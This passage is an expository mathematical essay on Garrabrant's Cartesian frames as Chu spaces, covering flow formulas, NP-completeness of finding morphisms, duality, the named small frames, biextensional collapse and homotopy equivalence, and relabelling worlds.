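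For finite Chu spaces, he also proves that there is a morphism from C to D exactly when every flow sentence (a flow formula with no free variables) that is true of C is also true of D. If the sentences do carry over, one can build g and h one value at a time, always choosing a match that has all the flow properties of the original. If the construction got stuck at a row a of C, each row b of D would lack some flow property that a has. Joining these properties with "and", one for each b, and putting "there is a row" in front would then give a flow sentence that is true of C and false of D, contrary to assumption. A similar argument with "for every column" and "or" finds the values of h.

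Most Cartesian frames have more than two worlds, and Feferman's *Ah, Chu!* lists Chu spaces with k values among the questions left to explore. For finite frames, though, the same construction works if one starts from the statements a · e = w, with w any world. So whenever there is no morphism from one finite frame to another, some flow sentence is true of the first and false of the second. In the driver's case, that sentence is "there is a road that gives a 6 in all weather", which is true with the countryside road and false without it. Other flow sentences compare two rows column by column, which a list of ensurable sets can't do. For example, "there are two rows such that, in every column, one gives w₀ and the other gives w₁" is true of the matching-pennies frame.

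Feferman found a different proof of the general theorem. He noticed that flow formulas behave with respect to rows like the familiar formulas that stay true when a structure grows, and with respect to columns like those that stay true when it shrinks. This led him to consider only the simplest morphisms, in which A is a subset of B, F is a subset of E, and both functions map each element to itself. He shows that any statement preserved by all of these morphisms is equivalent to a flow formula. His proof describes both Chu spaces as parts of one larger structure and applies an *interpolation theorem*. Given a valid implication from φ to ψ, such a theorem supplies a statement that φ implies, that implies ψ, and that uses only their shared vocabulary. Feferman controls which quantifiers this intermediate statement can contain to ensure that it is a flow formula.

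However, Feferman lets flow formulas contain "a₀ and a₁ are different rows", which the simplest morphisms preserve but others don't. The others fail because g may send two rows to the same row, as it does when the driver takes the highway every time. Parente (2024) repairs the definition in *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms*. His flow formulas may state that two rows are equal or that two columns are different, but not that two rows are different or that two columns are equal.

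Parente also proves a result that van Benthem had only suggested. If g reaches every row of D, then statements with "for every row" also carry over, and they are the only additional first-order statements that do. In the raincoat example, the agent loses its ability to observe the rain because g misses one row, the raincoat. Removing columns without adding rows would have preserved that ability.

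### How hard is it to find a morphism?

Garrabrant knew of no efficient general way to decide whether one frame has a morphism to another, and he conjectured that the problem might be NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's size. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also reduces to it. An efficient method for any NP-complete problem would give one for all of them, and most computer scientists think none exists.

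For finite frames, deciding whether a morphism exists is in NP, because the morphism itself serves as the proof of a "yes" answer. Writing down g and h takes one entry for each element of A and one for each element of F, and checking them means comparing two worlds for each pair (a, f). *On Computer Integrated Rationalized Crossword Puzzle Manufacturing* (Engel, Holzer et al., 2012) uses much the same argument for real crosswords, guessing the letters and then looking up the words.

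The remaining step is to prove hardness, which follows from research on crosswords. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that filling a crossword from a word list is NP-complete in general. *Filling Crosswords is Very Hard* (Gourvès, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) studies a version that matches frames almost exactly. Every across word crosses every down word, the solver can use a word more than once, and the alphabet has only two letters. The paper shows how to turn any case of the *independent set* problem, a standard NP-complete problem, into such a puzzle. The independent set problem is to decide whether a network has k points with no direct link between any two of them.

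Their construction is simpler for frames, because a frame puzzle lists across and down words separately, whereas they had to distinguish them by length. Take a network in which every point has at least one link. Let D have a row for each point and a column for each link, with a 1 where the point is an end of the link and a 0 elsewhere. For three points x, y and z in a line, with links xy and yz, D is as follows.

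| | xy | yz |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 1 |
| z | 0 | 1 |

Let C have k rows, and let its columns be all those with at most one 1. When k = 2, C has three columns.

| | e₀ | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A morphism from C to D is then a choice of k points, one for each row of C, such that no link's column contains two 1s. A link's column would contain two 1s if both of its points were chosen, or if one of them were chosen twice. The solutions are therefore exactly the sets of k points with no links between them. In the example, x and z work, and the table has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). If x and z were linked as well, there would be no solution, and so no morphism.

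An efficient test for whether a morphism exists would therefore solve the independent set problem efficiently. So the decision problem is NP-complete, as Garrabrant conjectured, even for frames with only two possible worlds.

Deciding whether a morphism exists gets harder as the number of rows grows. If C has k rows and D has m, one can try all mᵏ choices of g and look up each resulting column among C's columns, which is quick when k is small. Gourvès and colleagues show that, under a widely used assumption about how long logical puzzles take to solve, no method can have an exponent that grows more slowly than k. Comparing what the two agents can ensure is much easier. For each row of C, one checks whether D has a row that contains no worlds beyond those in C's row. If any row of C fails this test, there is no morphism. If they all pass, D's agent can guarantee everything that C's agent can,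 but one must still solve the harder problem to learn whether a morphism exists.

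## Duality and the smallest frames

Swapping the rows and columns of a frame's matrix gives another frame over the same worlds, called its **dual**. The dual of C = (A, E, ·) is C* = (E, A, ⋆), where e ⋆ a = a · e. The dual of the two-row umbrella frame is as follows.

| | u | n |
|---|---|---|
| r | ur | nr |
| s | us | ns |

The agent of this frame is the weather. It can ensure rain, {ur, nr}, or sun, {us, ns}, but it cannot control the umbrella. Transposing a matrix twice restores it, so C** = C.

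An agent can *prevent* a set if it can ensure the set's complement. Garrabrant (2020) notes in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* that the agent of C can never ensure a set that the agent of C* can prevent. If some row a were wholly inside S and some column e wholly outside it, the world a · e would be both in S and not in S. Sometimes the agent of C cannot ensure a set and the agent of C* cannot prevent it either. In the matching-pennies frame, for example, no row guarantees w₀ and no column rules it out.

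### Reversing the arrows

Let (g, h) be a morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆), so that g: A → B and h: F → E. Then (h, g) is a morphism from D* to C*. Here h maps the agent options of D*, which form F, to those of C*, which form E. Similarly, g maps the environment options of C*, which form A, to those of D*, which form B. The adjointness condition requires that h(f) and a give the same world in C* as f and g(a) give in D*. This holds because those worlds are a · h(f) and g(a) ⋆ f, which are equal since (g, h) is a morphism.

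Transposition also reverses the order of composition. The composite (g₁ ∘ g₀, h₀ ∘ h₁) becomes (h₀ ∘ h₁, g₁ ∘ g₀), which is (h₁, g₁) followed by (h₀, g₀). So transposition is a functor from Chu(W) to its opposite category, and transposing again undoes it. This makes Chu(W) isomorphic to its own opposite, or *self-dual*. Garrabrant and colleagues say that for their purposes this only means that "the transpose of a Cartesian frame is itself a Cartesian frame".

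One benefit of duality is that every theorem about frames yields a second theorem. If there is a morphism from C to D, every set ensurable in C is ensurable in D. Reversing the morphism gives one from D* to C*, so every set ensurable in D* is ensurable in C*. The environment, which plays the agent's role in the dual frame, can therefore ensure no more in D than in C. For example, when the driver knew only about the seaside road and the highway, a cloudy day guaranteed that she got a 5. Once she also knows about the countryside road, which gives a 6 in any weather, no weather guarantees a 5.

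Self-duality is a property of the whole category, and a single frame may have no morphism to or from its dual. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Rob Bensinger tried to list every frame with a morphism to the frame with rows (w₀, w₁) and (w₂, w₃), and he mistakenly included its dual, whose rows are (w₀, w₂) and (w₁, w₃). Garrabrant replied that the dual has ensurable sets that the original lacks, such as {w₀, w₂}, which contains neither of the original rows. The matching-pennies frame, by contrast, has a symmetric matrix, so it is the same as its dual apart from the names of the options.

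### Two meanings of "could"

If the columns represent the agent's uncertainty, transposing a frame swaps the "could" of choice, as in "I could take an umbrella", with the "could" of uncertainty, as in "it could rain". Garrabrant suspects that the swap may be doing something strange on this reading, but he also finds it suggestive. It swaps the question "What will I do?" with "What game am I playing?", and he expects that if one added probabilities, it would also swap the agent's *mixed strategies*, in which it picks its option at random with chosen odds, with its probabilistic beliefs.

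The symmetry between agent and environment comes from the definition of a frame. A and E are both bare sets, A × E differs from E × A only in the order of each pair, and nothing in the triple marks one of the sets as the agent. The same swap works for every Chu space, whatever its rows and columns stand for. nLab's *Chu construction* describes how it reproduces well-known dualities elsewhere in mathematics, such as Stone duality, which matches Boolean algebras (the algebra of "and", "or" and "not") with certain topological spaces. Boolean algebras involve no choice, so the existence of the symmetry can't be evidence that choosing and being uncertain are alike.

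Adding preferences does not necessarily break the symmetry. If both sides have utility functions, transposing the frame swaps the players of a game. The symmetry fails when only one side has preferences, as when an agent's environment is the weather.

Probability raises a harder problem, because a frame doesn't include probabilities and so can't distinguish a belief from a mixed strategy. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%. In the dual frame, this number belongs to a row and describes a weather agent that plays rain three times in ten. Expected value is calculated the same way in both cases, as a weighted average over r and s. But an agent may set the odds of its mixed strategy however it likes, usually to get something it wants, whereas setting its belief about rain that way would be wishful thinking.

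Under Garrabrant's definitions, duality only partly exchanges observation and control. If the agent of C can observe S, then every column of C is wholly inside S or wholly outside it, so the environment determines whether S occurs. If there is at least one column of each kind, the agent of C* can control S. The converse is false. In the two-row umbrella frame, the weather controls whether it rains, but the agent can't observe the rain.

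The symmetry therefore seems to result mostly from what frames leave out. It is still convenient because it halves the number of proofs, and it is natural when the environment consists of other agents who make their own choices.

### Frames with at most one option on a side

Five very small frames have their own names. *cartesian frames definitions*, a reference list for Garrabrant's posts, includes all five, along with versions of two of them restricted to a set S of worlds. The symbols 0, ⊤, 1 and ⊥ come from linear logic, where they stand for logical constants.

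| Frame | Agent options | Environment options | Dual | Ensurable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | one | ⊤ | none |
| ⊤ | one | none | 0 | all, even the empty set |
| null | none | none | null | none |
| 1 | one | one for each world in W | ⊥ | only W |
| ⊥ | one for each world in W | one | 1 | all except the empty set |
| 1_S | one | one for each world in S | ⊥_S | those that contain S |
| ⊥_S | one for each world in S | one | 1_S | those that share a world with S |

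In 1, the single row lists every world once, and the environment picks which one comes about. Garrabrant compares the agent of 1_S to a powerless bystander whom the environment has promised a world in S. In ⊥, the single column lists every world once, and the agent picks. The agent of ⊥_S can pick any world in S. For the four umbrella worlds, 1 is the row (ur, us, nr, ns) and ⊥ is the same list written as a column. Apart from repeated columns, every frame with exactly one agent option is 1_S, where S is the frame's image.

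The matrices of 0, ⊤ and null have no cells, so no world occurs in them. If S is empty, 1_S has one row and no columns, so it is ⊤, and ⊥_S has one column and no rows, so it is 0.

There is exactly one morphism from 0 to each frame C = (A, E, ·). It consists of the only function from the empty set to A and the only function from E to a one-element set. The adjointness condition holds automatically because 0 has no agent options. So 0 is initial in Chu(W). By duality, ⊤ is terminal, meaning every frame has exactly one morphism to it.

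If morphisms point towards stronger agents, ⊤ has the strongest agent. That agent can ensure any set of worlds S, because "every column gives a world in S" is true when there are no columns. Its one option ensures both S and the complement of S, but never leads to a world. Because this agent can observe and control every set, Garrabrant's theorem that no set is both observable and controllable requires an environment with at least one option. The agent of 0, by contrast, has no options, so it can't ensure even W, the property that something happens.

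Null lies between these two. There are morphisms from 0 to null and from null to ⊤, but none in the other direction, because each would require a function from a one-element set to the empty set. Null complicates theorems about sums, the coproducts in which an agent can play either of two frames. Garrabrant proves for all frames except null that the agent of a sum can ensure exactly what it could ensure in one frame or the other, and shows how this fails for null. In a frame with one row, one column and the world w, the agent can ensure only the sets that contain w, while the agent of null can ensure nothing. Each environment option of their sum is a pair of responses, one for each frame, and null has no responses to put in a pair. The sum therefore has one row and no columns, so its agent can ensure everything.

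Garrabrant suggests that one can reasonably think of null as not a real frame. Excluding it would do little harm, since null is its own dual and no two other frames sum to it. Excluding every frame with an empty set of options would do more harm, because it would also remove 0 and ⊤ from Chu(W).

### Recovering the rows and columns

In Set, a function from a one-element set to X picks out one element of X, so one can describe the elements of X using only these functions. Similarly, a morphism from the frame 1 to a frame C picks out one of the agent's options in C.

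Let i be the only agent option of 1, so that i ⋆ w = w for every world w. A morphism (g, h) from 1 to C consists of a function g that sends i to some agent option a of C, and a function h from E to W. By the adjointness condition, for every e in E,

h(e) = i ⋆ h(e) = g(i) · e = a · e.

If g maps to the option a, then h must be the row of a. Every a gives a morphism in this way, so the morphisms from 1 to C correspond one to one with the agent options of C.

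Garrabrant and colleagues do the matching calculation for columns. Let j be the only environment option of ⊥, so that w ⋆ j = w. A morphism (g, h) from C to ⊥ has a function h that sends j to some environment option e of C, and a function g from A to W. For every a in A,

g(a) = g(a) ⋆ j = a · h(j) = a · e.

This time g must be the column of e, so the morphisms from C to ⊥ correspond one to one with the environment options of C.

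Composing the morphism for a with the morphism for e gives a morphism from 1 to ⊥, whose forward function sends i to a and then to a · e. Since the agent options of ⊥ are the worlds, there is exactly one morphism from 1 to ⊥ for each world, and the composite is the one for a · e. Evaluation is therefore composition of morphisms. The two-row umbrella frame has two morphisms from 1 and two to ⊥, and their four composites give the four worlds.

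The maps between frames fit the same pattern. Given a morphism from C to D, one can put the morphism for a in front of it, which gives the morphism for g(a). One can also put the morphism for f after it, which gives the morphism for h(f). Doing both produces a morphism from 1 to ⊥, and the order in which one composes the three arrows makes no difference. One order gives the world g(a) ⋆ f and the other gives a · h(f), so the adjointness condition is a case of the associative law. Someone who knew only how the arrows of Chu(W) compose, and which two objects were 1 and ⊥, could rebuild every frame's matrix up to the names of its options and worlds. (The terminal object can't replace 1 here, as it does in Set, because ⊤ has a morphism to C only if C has no environment options. ⊥ has a further role as the dualizing object of the Chu construction.)

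Ensurability can now be defined using only morphisms. A morphism from 1_S to C picks out a row of C, as before, but h must send every column to a world in S. Such a morphism therefore exists exactly when S is ensurable in C. The proof that morphisms preserve ensurability now takes one step, composing the morphism from 1_S to C with the one from C to D.

Garrabrant treats controllable sets similarly. Let T be the complement of S, and let 2_S be the sum of 1_S and 1_T. The agent of 2_S decides whether the world is in S or in T, and the environment chooses one world from each set. If S is {ur, us}, 2_S has two rows and four columns.

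| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | ur | us | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns | nr | ns |

A morphism from a sum to C amounts to a pair of morphisms to C, one from each part. So there is a morphism from 2_S to C exactly when C's agent can ensure S and can ensure T. For the two-row umbrella frame, the morphism keeps the first and last columns and drops the two in which the weather depends on whether the agent has an umbrella.

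Morphisms from 1 to C can differ even when the corresponding agent options have the same effect on the world. If two rows of C are identical, so that they lead to the same world for every environment option, they still give two different morphisms, with the same h but different g.

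## Biextensional equivalence and collapse: removing duplicate options

Suppose the agent in the umbrella example owns a black umbrella and a blue one, and the modeller's worlds don't include the umbrella's colour. The frame then has three rows.

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| black umbrella | ur | us |
| blue umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |

For most purposes this is the same situation as the two-row umbrella frame. Garrabrant and colleagues say that two acts with exactly the same outcomes are the same act as far as the agent is concerned. But the two frames are not isomorphic. A morphism (g, h) is an isomorphism exactly when g and h are both one-to-one correspondences, and there is no such correspondence between three rows and two. Renaming options or reordering rows and columns gives an isomorphic frame, but deleting the blue umbrella's row does not. The theory therefore mostly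 uses a looser relation, biextensional equivalence, which ignores duplicates.

### The collapse

A frame is **biextensional** if no two rows are identical and no two columns are identical. In the literature on Chu spaces, a space without repeated rows is called *separable* (or *separated*), and one without repeated columns is called *extensional*. Droste and Zhang compare rows to points and columns to open sets. Under this comparison, any two points in a separable space differ in which open sets contain them.

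Any frame C = (A, E, ·) can be turned into a biextensional one, its **biextensional collapse** Ĉ, in three steps.

1. Call two agent options a₀ and a₁ equivalent if a₀ · e = a₁ · e for every e in E. Group equivalent options into classes. Write â for the class that contains a, and Â for the set of all the classes.
2. Call two environment options e₀ and e₁ equivalent if a · e₀ = a · e₁ for every a in A. Group them in the same way, and write ê and Ê.
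3. Let Ĉ be the frame with agent options Â and environment options Ê, in which â and ê give the world a · e.

The last step works only if every member of a class gives the same result. This holds because if a₀ is equivalent to a₁ and e₀ to e₁, then a₀ · e₀ = a₁ · e₀ = a₁ · e₁. The result also has no duplicates, because if a₀ and a₁ are in different classes, their rows differ in some column e, so the rows of their classes differ in column ê.

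One can collapse a frame on paper by crossing out every row that repeats an earlier row and every column that repeats an earlier column. The order doesn't matter, and one pass over each is enough. Crossing out a duplicate row can't make two different columns identical, because any difference between them in that row also appears in the copy that remains.

Garrabrant's example starts from two frames with three rows and three columns each. Call them C and D.

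| C | e₀ | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
| a₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₃ |
| a₂ | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |

| D | f₀ | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | w₂ | w₃ | w₂ |
| b₁ | w₀ | w₁ | w₀ |
| b₂ | w₂ | w₃ | w₂ |

In C, row a₂ repeats a₀ and column e₂ repeats e₁. Removing a₂ and e₂ leaves the rows (w₀, w₁) and (w₂, w₃). In D, row b₂ repeats b₀ and column f₂ repeats f₀. Removing b₂ and f₂ leaves the rows (w₂, w₃) and (w₀, w₁). These are the same two rows in a different order, so the collapses are isomorphic.

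C and D themselves are not isomorphic, even though they have the same size. The world w₁ occurs four times in C and only once in D, and an isomorphism preserves the number of times each world occurs.

Two frames C and D are **biextensionally equivalent**, written C ≃ D, if their collapses are isomorphic. Each frame is equivalent to exactly one biextensional frame, up to the names and order of its options.

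### Homotopic morphisms

Another definition of the same relation uses only morphisms. It begins by calling two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) **homotopic** if the mixed pair (g₀, h₁) is also a morphism.

The word "homotopic" comes from topology, where two maps are homotopic if one can be continuously deformed into the other. Garrabrant and colleagues think of the mixed pair as a sort of deformation from the first morphism to the second, since it has the second's backward function but still has the first's forward function.

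This amounts to having the same matrix, or filled crossword. The mixed pair is a morphism if, for every a and f,

g₀(a) ⋆ f = a · h₁(f).

The left side is the entry at a and f in the matrix of (g₀, h₀), and the right side is the same entry in the matrix of (g₁, h₁). So the mixed pair satisfies the adjointness condition exactly when the two matrices agree in every cell. It follows that homotopy is an equivalence relation, and that the other mixed pair, (g₁, h₀), is also a morphism.

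For example, the two-row umbrella frame has two obvious morphisms to the frame with a black and a blue umbrella. One sends u to the black umbrella and the other sends it to the blue one, and both leave the weather unchanged. They have the same matrix, so they are homotopic.

The matching-pennies frame has two morphisms to itself that are not homotopic. One is the identity, whose matrix is the frame's own, with rows (w₀, w₁) and (w₁, w₀). The other is the flip, which swaps the two rows and the two columns. The flip is a morphism because changing both coins preserves whether they match. In its matrix, the entry at a₀ and e₀ is the world that a₁ and e₀ give in the frame, which is w₁. The full rows are (w₁, w₀) and (w₀, w₁), so the two matrices differ in every cell. Combining the identity's map on rows with the flip's map on columns does not give a morphism, because swapping only the columns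 turns matches into mismatches.

Composition respects homotopy. Let (g, h) be a morphism from C to D and (j, k) a morphism from D to a third frame. The entry at a and q in the composite's matrix equals the entry at g(a) and q in the matrix of (j, k), so replacing (j, k) with a homotopic morphism leaves the composite's matrix unchanged. It also equals the entry at a and k(q) in the matrix of (g, h), so replacing (g, h) with a homotopic morphism leaves the composite's matrix unchanged too.

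### Why the two definitions agree

Two frames C and D are **homotopy equivalent** if there are morphisms (g, h) from C to D and (j, k) from D to C whose composites, in both orders, are homotopic to the identity. This is a weaker condition than isomorphism, which requires the composites to equal the identity.

Since the matrix of the identity on C is C's own matrix, a round trip from C to D and back is homotopic to the identity exactly when j(g(a)) has the same row as a, for every a; that is, when it sends each option to itself or to a duplicate. In that case, h(k(e)) also has the same column as e, for every e.

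This requires more than a morphism in each direction. The handshake frame and the frame whose single cell is w₀ have morphisms both ways, but the round trip from the handshake frame maps reaching out to holding back, which has a different row.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that homotopy equivalence is the same relation as biextensional equivalence. The proof has three parts.

**Every frame is homotopy equivalent to its collapse.** To define a morphism (g, h) from C to Ĉ, let g send each agent option to its class, and let h, which goes from Ê to E, send each class of columns to one representative. To define a morphism (j, k) from Ĉ to C, let j send each class of rows to one representative, and let k send each environment option to its class. Any representatives work, since members of a class give the same worlds. The composite from Ĉ to itself sends each class to its representative and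 back to the class, so it is the identity. The composite from C to itself sends each option to the representative of its class. That may be a different option, but it has the same row, so the composite is homotopic to the identity.

**Homotopy equivalent frames without duplicates are isomorphic.** The round trip sends a to an option with the same row, which must be a itself if C is biextensional. The same argument applies to C's columns and to D's rows and columns, so g and j are inverses, and so are h and k.

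In the general case, if C is homotopy equivalent to D, then Ĉ is homotopy equivalent to C, to D, and so to D̂. Neither collapse has duplicates, so they are isomorphic. Conversely, if the collapses are isomorphic, then C is homotopy equivalent to Ĉ, to D̂, and so to D. Both directions use the fact that composition respects homotopy.

Choosing representatives requires the axiom of choice in an infinite frame, but not in a finite one. The axiom is the principle that, for any collection of nonempty sets, one can pick a member from every set at once. To see why it is needed, take a function p from a set X onto a set Y, and a frame over Y with a single row in which column x holds p(x). A morphism from this frame to its collapse must pick, for every y in Y, some x with p(x) = y. The claim that this is always possible is equivalent to the axiom of choice. Comparing two collapses involves no choices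 of this kind, so without the axiom, two frames could be equivalent under one definition but not the other.

For specific matrices, crossing out duplicates is much easier than looking for four functions. For the frames C and D above, four morphisms from C to D match up the two collapses, because row a₁ can go to b₀ or b₂, column f₁ can go to e₁ or e₂, and everything else is forced. All four are homotopic. The morphism definition is better for proving general results, such as that equivalence respects sums. That is, if C ≃ C′, then the frame in which the agent can play either C or D is equivalent to the one in which it can play either C′ or D.

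### Is there a natural map from a frame to its collapse?

A reader of Garrabrant's posts asked whether collapse has a universal property, as the product of two sets does. One might hope for a standard morphism from C to Ĉ such that every morphism from C to a biextensional frame passes through it in exactly one way.

Collapse is at least a functor, as Manzouri (2017), in *The Double Category of Paired Dialgebras on the Chu Category*, shows. A morphism (g, h) from C to D gives a morphism from Ĉ to D̂, which sends the class of a to the class of g(a), and the class of f to the class of h(f). This works because g sends duplicates to duplicates. If a₀ and a₁ have the same row, then for every f,

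g(a₀) ⋆ f = a₀ · h(f) = a₁ · h(f) = g(a₁) ⋆ f.

But a functor only explains how to collapse morphisms along with frames. It doesn't supply a morphism between C and Ĉ, and here the directions clash. Sending each option to its class gives a function from A to Â and another from E to Ê. A morphism from C to Ĉ needs the function on columns to go the other way, from Ê to E, while a morphism from Ĉ to C needs a function from Â to A. (The directions are easy to get wrong. Manzouri lists the merging of columns as a morphism out of C, but the function from E to Ê is the backward half of a morphism into C.)

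One can choose representatives, as in the proof above, but not in a natural way. In a frame with two rows, two columns and the world w in all four cells, a morphism to the collapse has to pick one of the two columns. Swapping the columns leaves the matrix unchanged, so a rule that ignored the names of the options would have no basis for picking either one. Similarly, a morphism from the collapse to the frame has to pick one of two interchangeable rows.

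The reader then suggested merging the rows and the columns separately as a solution. Barr (1998), in *The separated extensional Chu category*, had already proved the results this requires for Chu spaces in general. Let sC be C with only its identical rows merged. A natural morphism from C to sC sends each agent option to its class and leaves the columns unchanged. Every morphism (g, h) from C to a frame without duplicate rows passes through sC in exactly one way, because g sends options with identical rows to options with identical rows, which in such a frame are the same option. Category theorists call the frames without duplicate rows *reflective*.

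Merging columns is the dual operation. Let eC be C with only its identical columns merged. The natural morphism goes from eC to C, and every morphism to C from a frame without duplicate columns passes through eC in exactly one way, so the frames without duplicate columns form a *coreflective* subcategory.

Merging C's rows and then its columns gives the collapse, with one arrow for each step:

C → sC ← Ĉ.

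The arrows point towards each other, so they don't compose. Merging the columns first gives a similar zigzag, C ← eC → Ĉ. Each half has a universal property, but collapse as a whole has no single natural map in either direction.

The two zigzags end at the same frame because the order of merging doesn't matter for sets, but it can matter for Chu spaces built from other objects. Barr gives an example with Banach spaces, which are vector spaces with a notion of length and no missing limits. Both sides of his Chu space are copies of the space of sequences whose terms have absolute values with a finite sum, and two sequences combine by multiplying them term by term and adding the products. Here the counterpart of merging also adjusts lengths and fills in limits. Treating the rows first enlarges only the copy on the row side, while treating the columns first enlarges only the other copy, so the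 two orders give different spaces.

The lack of a natural map from C to Ĉ is a minor problem, because it disappears if we count homotopic morphisms as equal. The morphisms that come from choosing representatives all have the same matrix, so they are homotopic to each other. Under this convention they are a single map, which is natural and an isomorphism.

### Thoughts and bears

Garrabrant also values the equivalence because it lets us be less realist about possible agents and environments, and care only about differences between possible worlds. If no division of the world into agent and environment is the true one, it is hard to take seriously a difference between two options that never affects which world results.

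If some differences inside an agent matter, Garrabrant includes them in the worlds. In his example, an agent chooses whether to think about green or red and whether to stay at home or go for a walk. The environment is either safe or has bears. The worlds in the left half of the table record the agent's thoughts, and those in the right half leave them out.

| | Safe | Bears | Safe, no thoughts | Bears, no thoughts |
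|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, home | w₀ | w₁ | w₈ | w₉ |
| Green, walk | w₂ | w₃ | w₁₀ | w₁₁ |
| Red, home | w₄ | w₅ | w₈ | w₉ |
| Red, walk | w₆ | w₇ | w₁₀ | w₁₁ |

The frame on the left is biextensional. Its worlds w₀ and w₄ differ only in what the agent is thinking about, but that difference makes their rows distinct. The frame on the right has two pairs of identical rows and collapses to a frame with rows (w₈, w₉) and (w₁₀, w₁₁), in which the agent only decides whether to go out. The two frames are not equivalent because they have no worlds in common. Relating them requires a map from the detailed worlds to the coarser ones.

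Garrabrant also describes a modeller who cares about the bears only if the agent might meet them.

| | Safe | Bears |
|---|---|---|
| Green, home | w₁₂ | w₁₂ |
| Green, walk | w₁₃ | w₁₄ |
| Red, home | w₁₅ | w₁₅ |
| Red, walk | w₁₆ | w₁₇ |

Some worlds repeat here, but there are no duplicate options, because the two columns differ whenever the agent goes for a walk. If the agent commits to staying at home, which deletes both walking rows, the columns become identical and collapse merges them into one. So whether two environment options count as different depends on what the agent can do.

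The modeller still has to decide which differences count, including whether thoughts matter, but does so once, when choosing W. That choice settles which rows and columns count as duplicates, so a reader who disagrees with the result can examine the choice of W.

### What survives and what gets lost

Equivalent frames have the same image, because deleting a duplicate row never removes the last occurrence of a world. They also have the same ensurable sets, because homotopy equivalence gives a morphism in each direction and every morphism preserves ensurability. Their controllable sets are equal for the same reason.

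Observation needs a separate argument because a morphism can destroy it, as the raincoat example showed. Garrabrant proves that the agents of equivalent frames can observe the same things. Suppose C's agent can observe S, and D is equivalent to C. We can carry any two options of D over to C, where some option copies the first when the world is in S and the second when it isn't. Carrying that option back gives D's agent an option that does the same with the original two. An option carried to C and back may return as a duplicate, but this doesn't affect the argument because duplicates lead to the same world in every environment.

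These results hold because each row has the same entries as its class, and every class comes from some row. Collapse therefore preserves the truth of any first-order statement about rows and columns that is built only from statements of the form a · e = w and never says whether two options are equal. "There are at least three rows" is not a statement of this kind, and collapse can make it false.

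Garrabrant uses equivalence to give a second definition of observation, which splits an agent into two parts. In the four-row umbrella frame, the agent sees the weather. The rain column and the sun column can each be made into a separate frame. These two frames combine into a new one, whose agent picks an option from each while the environment decides which of the two applies. Both parts have four rows, so the new frame has 4 × 4 = 16. Only two worlds are possible in the rain and two in the sun, so only four of the 16 rows are different, and they match the four original rows. In general, an agent can observe S exactly when its frame is equivalent to a combination of this kind, where one part has all its worlds in S and the other has none. Isomorphism would be too strict for this definition because it requires both frames to have the same number of rows.

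If a frame has five columns and no rows, all five columns are identical because there is no row in which they could differ, so the frame collapses to 0. Similarly, a frame with rows but no columns collapses to ⊤. Garrabrant can therefore restate his theorem about observation and control without mentioning the environment's options: no set is both observable and controllable in a frame unless the frame is equivalent to ⊤.

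Collapse discards the number of duplicates, which would matter to anyone who gave all options equal weight. An agent that picks a row at random from the frame with two umbrellas carries an umbrella with probability 2/3, but after collapse the probability is 1/2. Picking a random row and a random column gives w₁ with probability 4/9 in the frame C above, 1/9 in D, and 1/4 in their shared collapse.

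Equal weights over columns are just as sensitive to duplicates. Someone who knows nothing about the weather might give each column the same probability, and would then assign rain a higher probability if its column were listed twice. The equal weights cause this problem. If each column had its own probability, one could add the probabilities of identical columns when merging them, and every row would keep its expected utility. A version of the theory with probabilities could therefore keep collapse, as long as it merged columns this way and never got the probabilities by counting options.

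### The reduced normal form of a game

Game theorists remove duplicates too. In a game with several moves, a strategy specifies what a player would do at every point where they might have to move, including points that the strategy itself rules out. Suppose Ann can stop at once or continue. If she continues, Bob can stop or continue, and if he continues, Ann goes left or right.

| | Bob stops | Bob continues |
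|---|---|---|
| Stop (would go left) | x | x |
| Stop (would go right) | x | x |
| Continue, then left | y | l |
| Continue, then right | y | r |

This table is the game's normal form without the players' payoffs. The first two rows differ only in what Ann would do at a point she never reaches. The *reduced normal form* merges them, leaving three rows. Collapse does the same when Ann is the agent and Bob is the environment.

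The two operations don't always match. Game theorists often compare strategies by the payoffs they give to all the players, which amounts to using lists of payoffs as the worlds. Some also delete a strategy if a random mixture of others gives the same expected payoffs. Biextensional collapse keeps the corresponding row, because a frame has no probabilities or payoffs from which to calculate expected payoffs.

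With three or more players, collapse can merge more than the reduced normal form does. Suppose Bob and Carol each choose 0 or 1, and the outcome depends only on Ann's choice and whether their numbers match. The reduced normal form keeps both of Bob's choices and both of Carol's, because neither player has duplicates. But Ann's frame has a column for each pair of choices, and the columns for (0, 0) and (1, 1) are identical. Collapse leaves one column for a match and one for a mismatch, so the matrix no longer shows that two people were choosing.

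Game theorists disagree about whether the reduced normal form keeps everything that matters. If Ann continues in the game above, Bob's decision may depend on whether he expects her to go left or right, which her plan to stop at once doesn't settle. Solution concepts that test whether threats are credible, such as *subgame perfection*, depend on what each player would do at every point in the game, even at points that the player's own plan rules out. The merged row for stopping doesn't specify which way Ann would go if she continued. To represent this in a frame, a modeller has to include a column in which Ann continues despite her plan, with worlds that record which way she then goes.

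## Changing the set of worlds: coarser and finer descriptions

The choice of the set of worlds W affects which options count as duplicates and what an agent can observe. Morphisms only relate frames over the same W. A function between two sets of worlds can relate frames over different sets, such as Garrabrant's frames whose worlds include or leave out the agent's thoughts.

### Relabelling every cell

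Let p be a function from W to a set V, and let C = (A, E, ·) be a frame over W. Replacing every entry w in C's matrix with p(w) gives a frame over V, which Garrabrant and colleagues write as p°(C). It has the same agent and environment options as C, and its evaluation map sends a and e to p(a · e). If p reaches every element of V, they call V a coarse version of W, and W a refined version of V. They picture W as a plane divided into neighbourhoods, each a single world in V.

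Relabelling also carries morphisms across, with both of their functions unchanged. If (g, h) is a morphism from C to D, then g(a) ⋆ f and a · h(f) are the same world, so p sends them to the same element of V:

p(g(a) ⋆ f) = p(a · h(f)).

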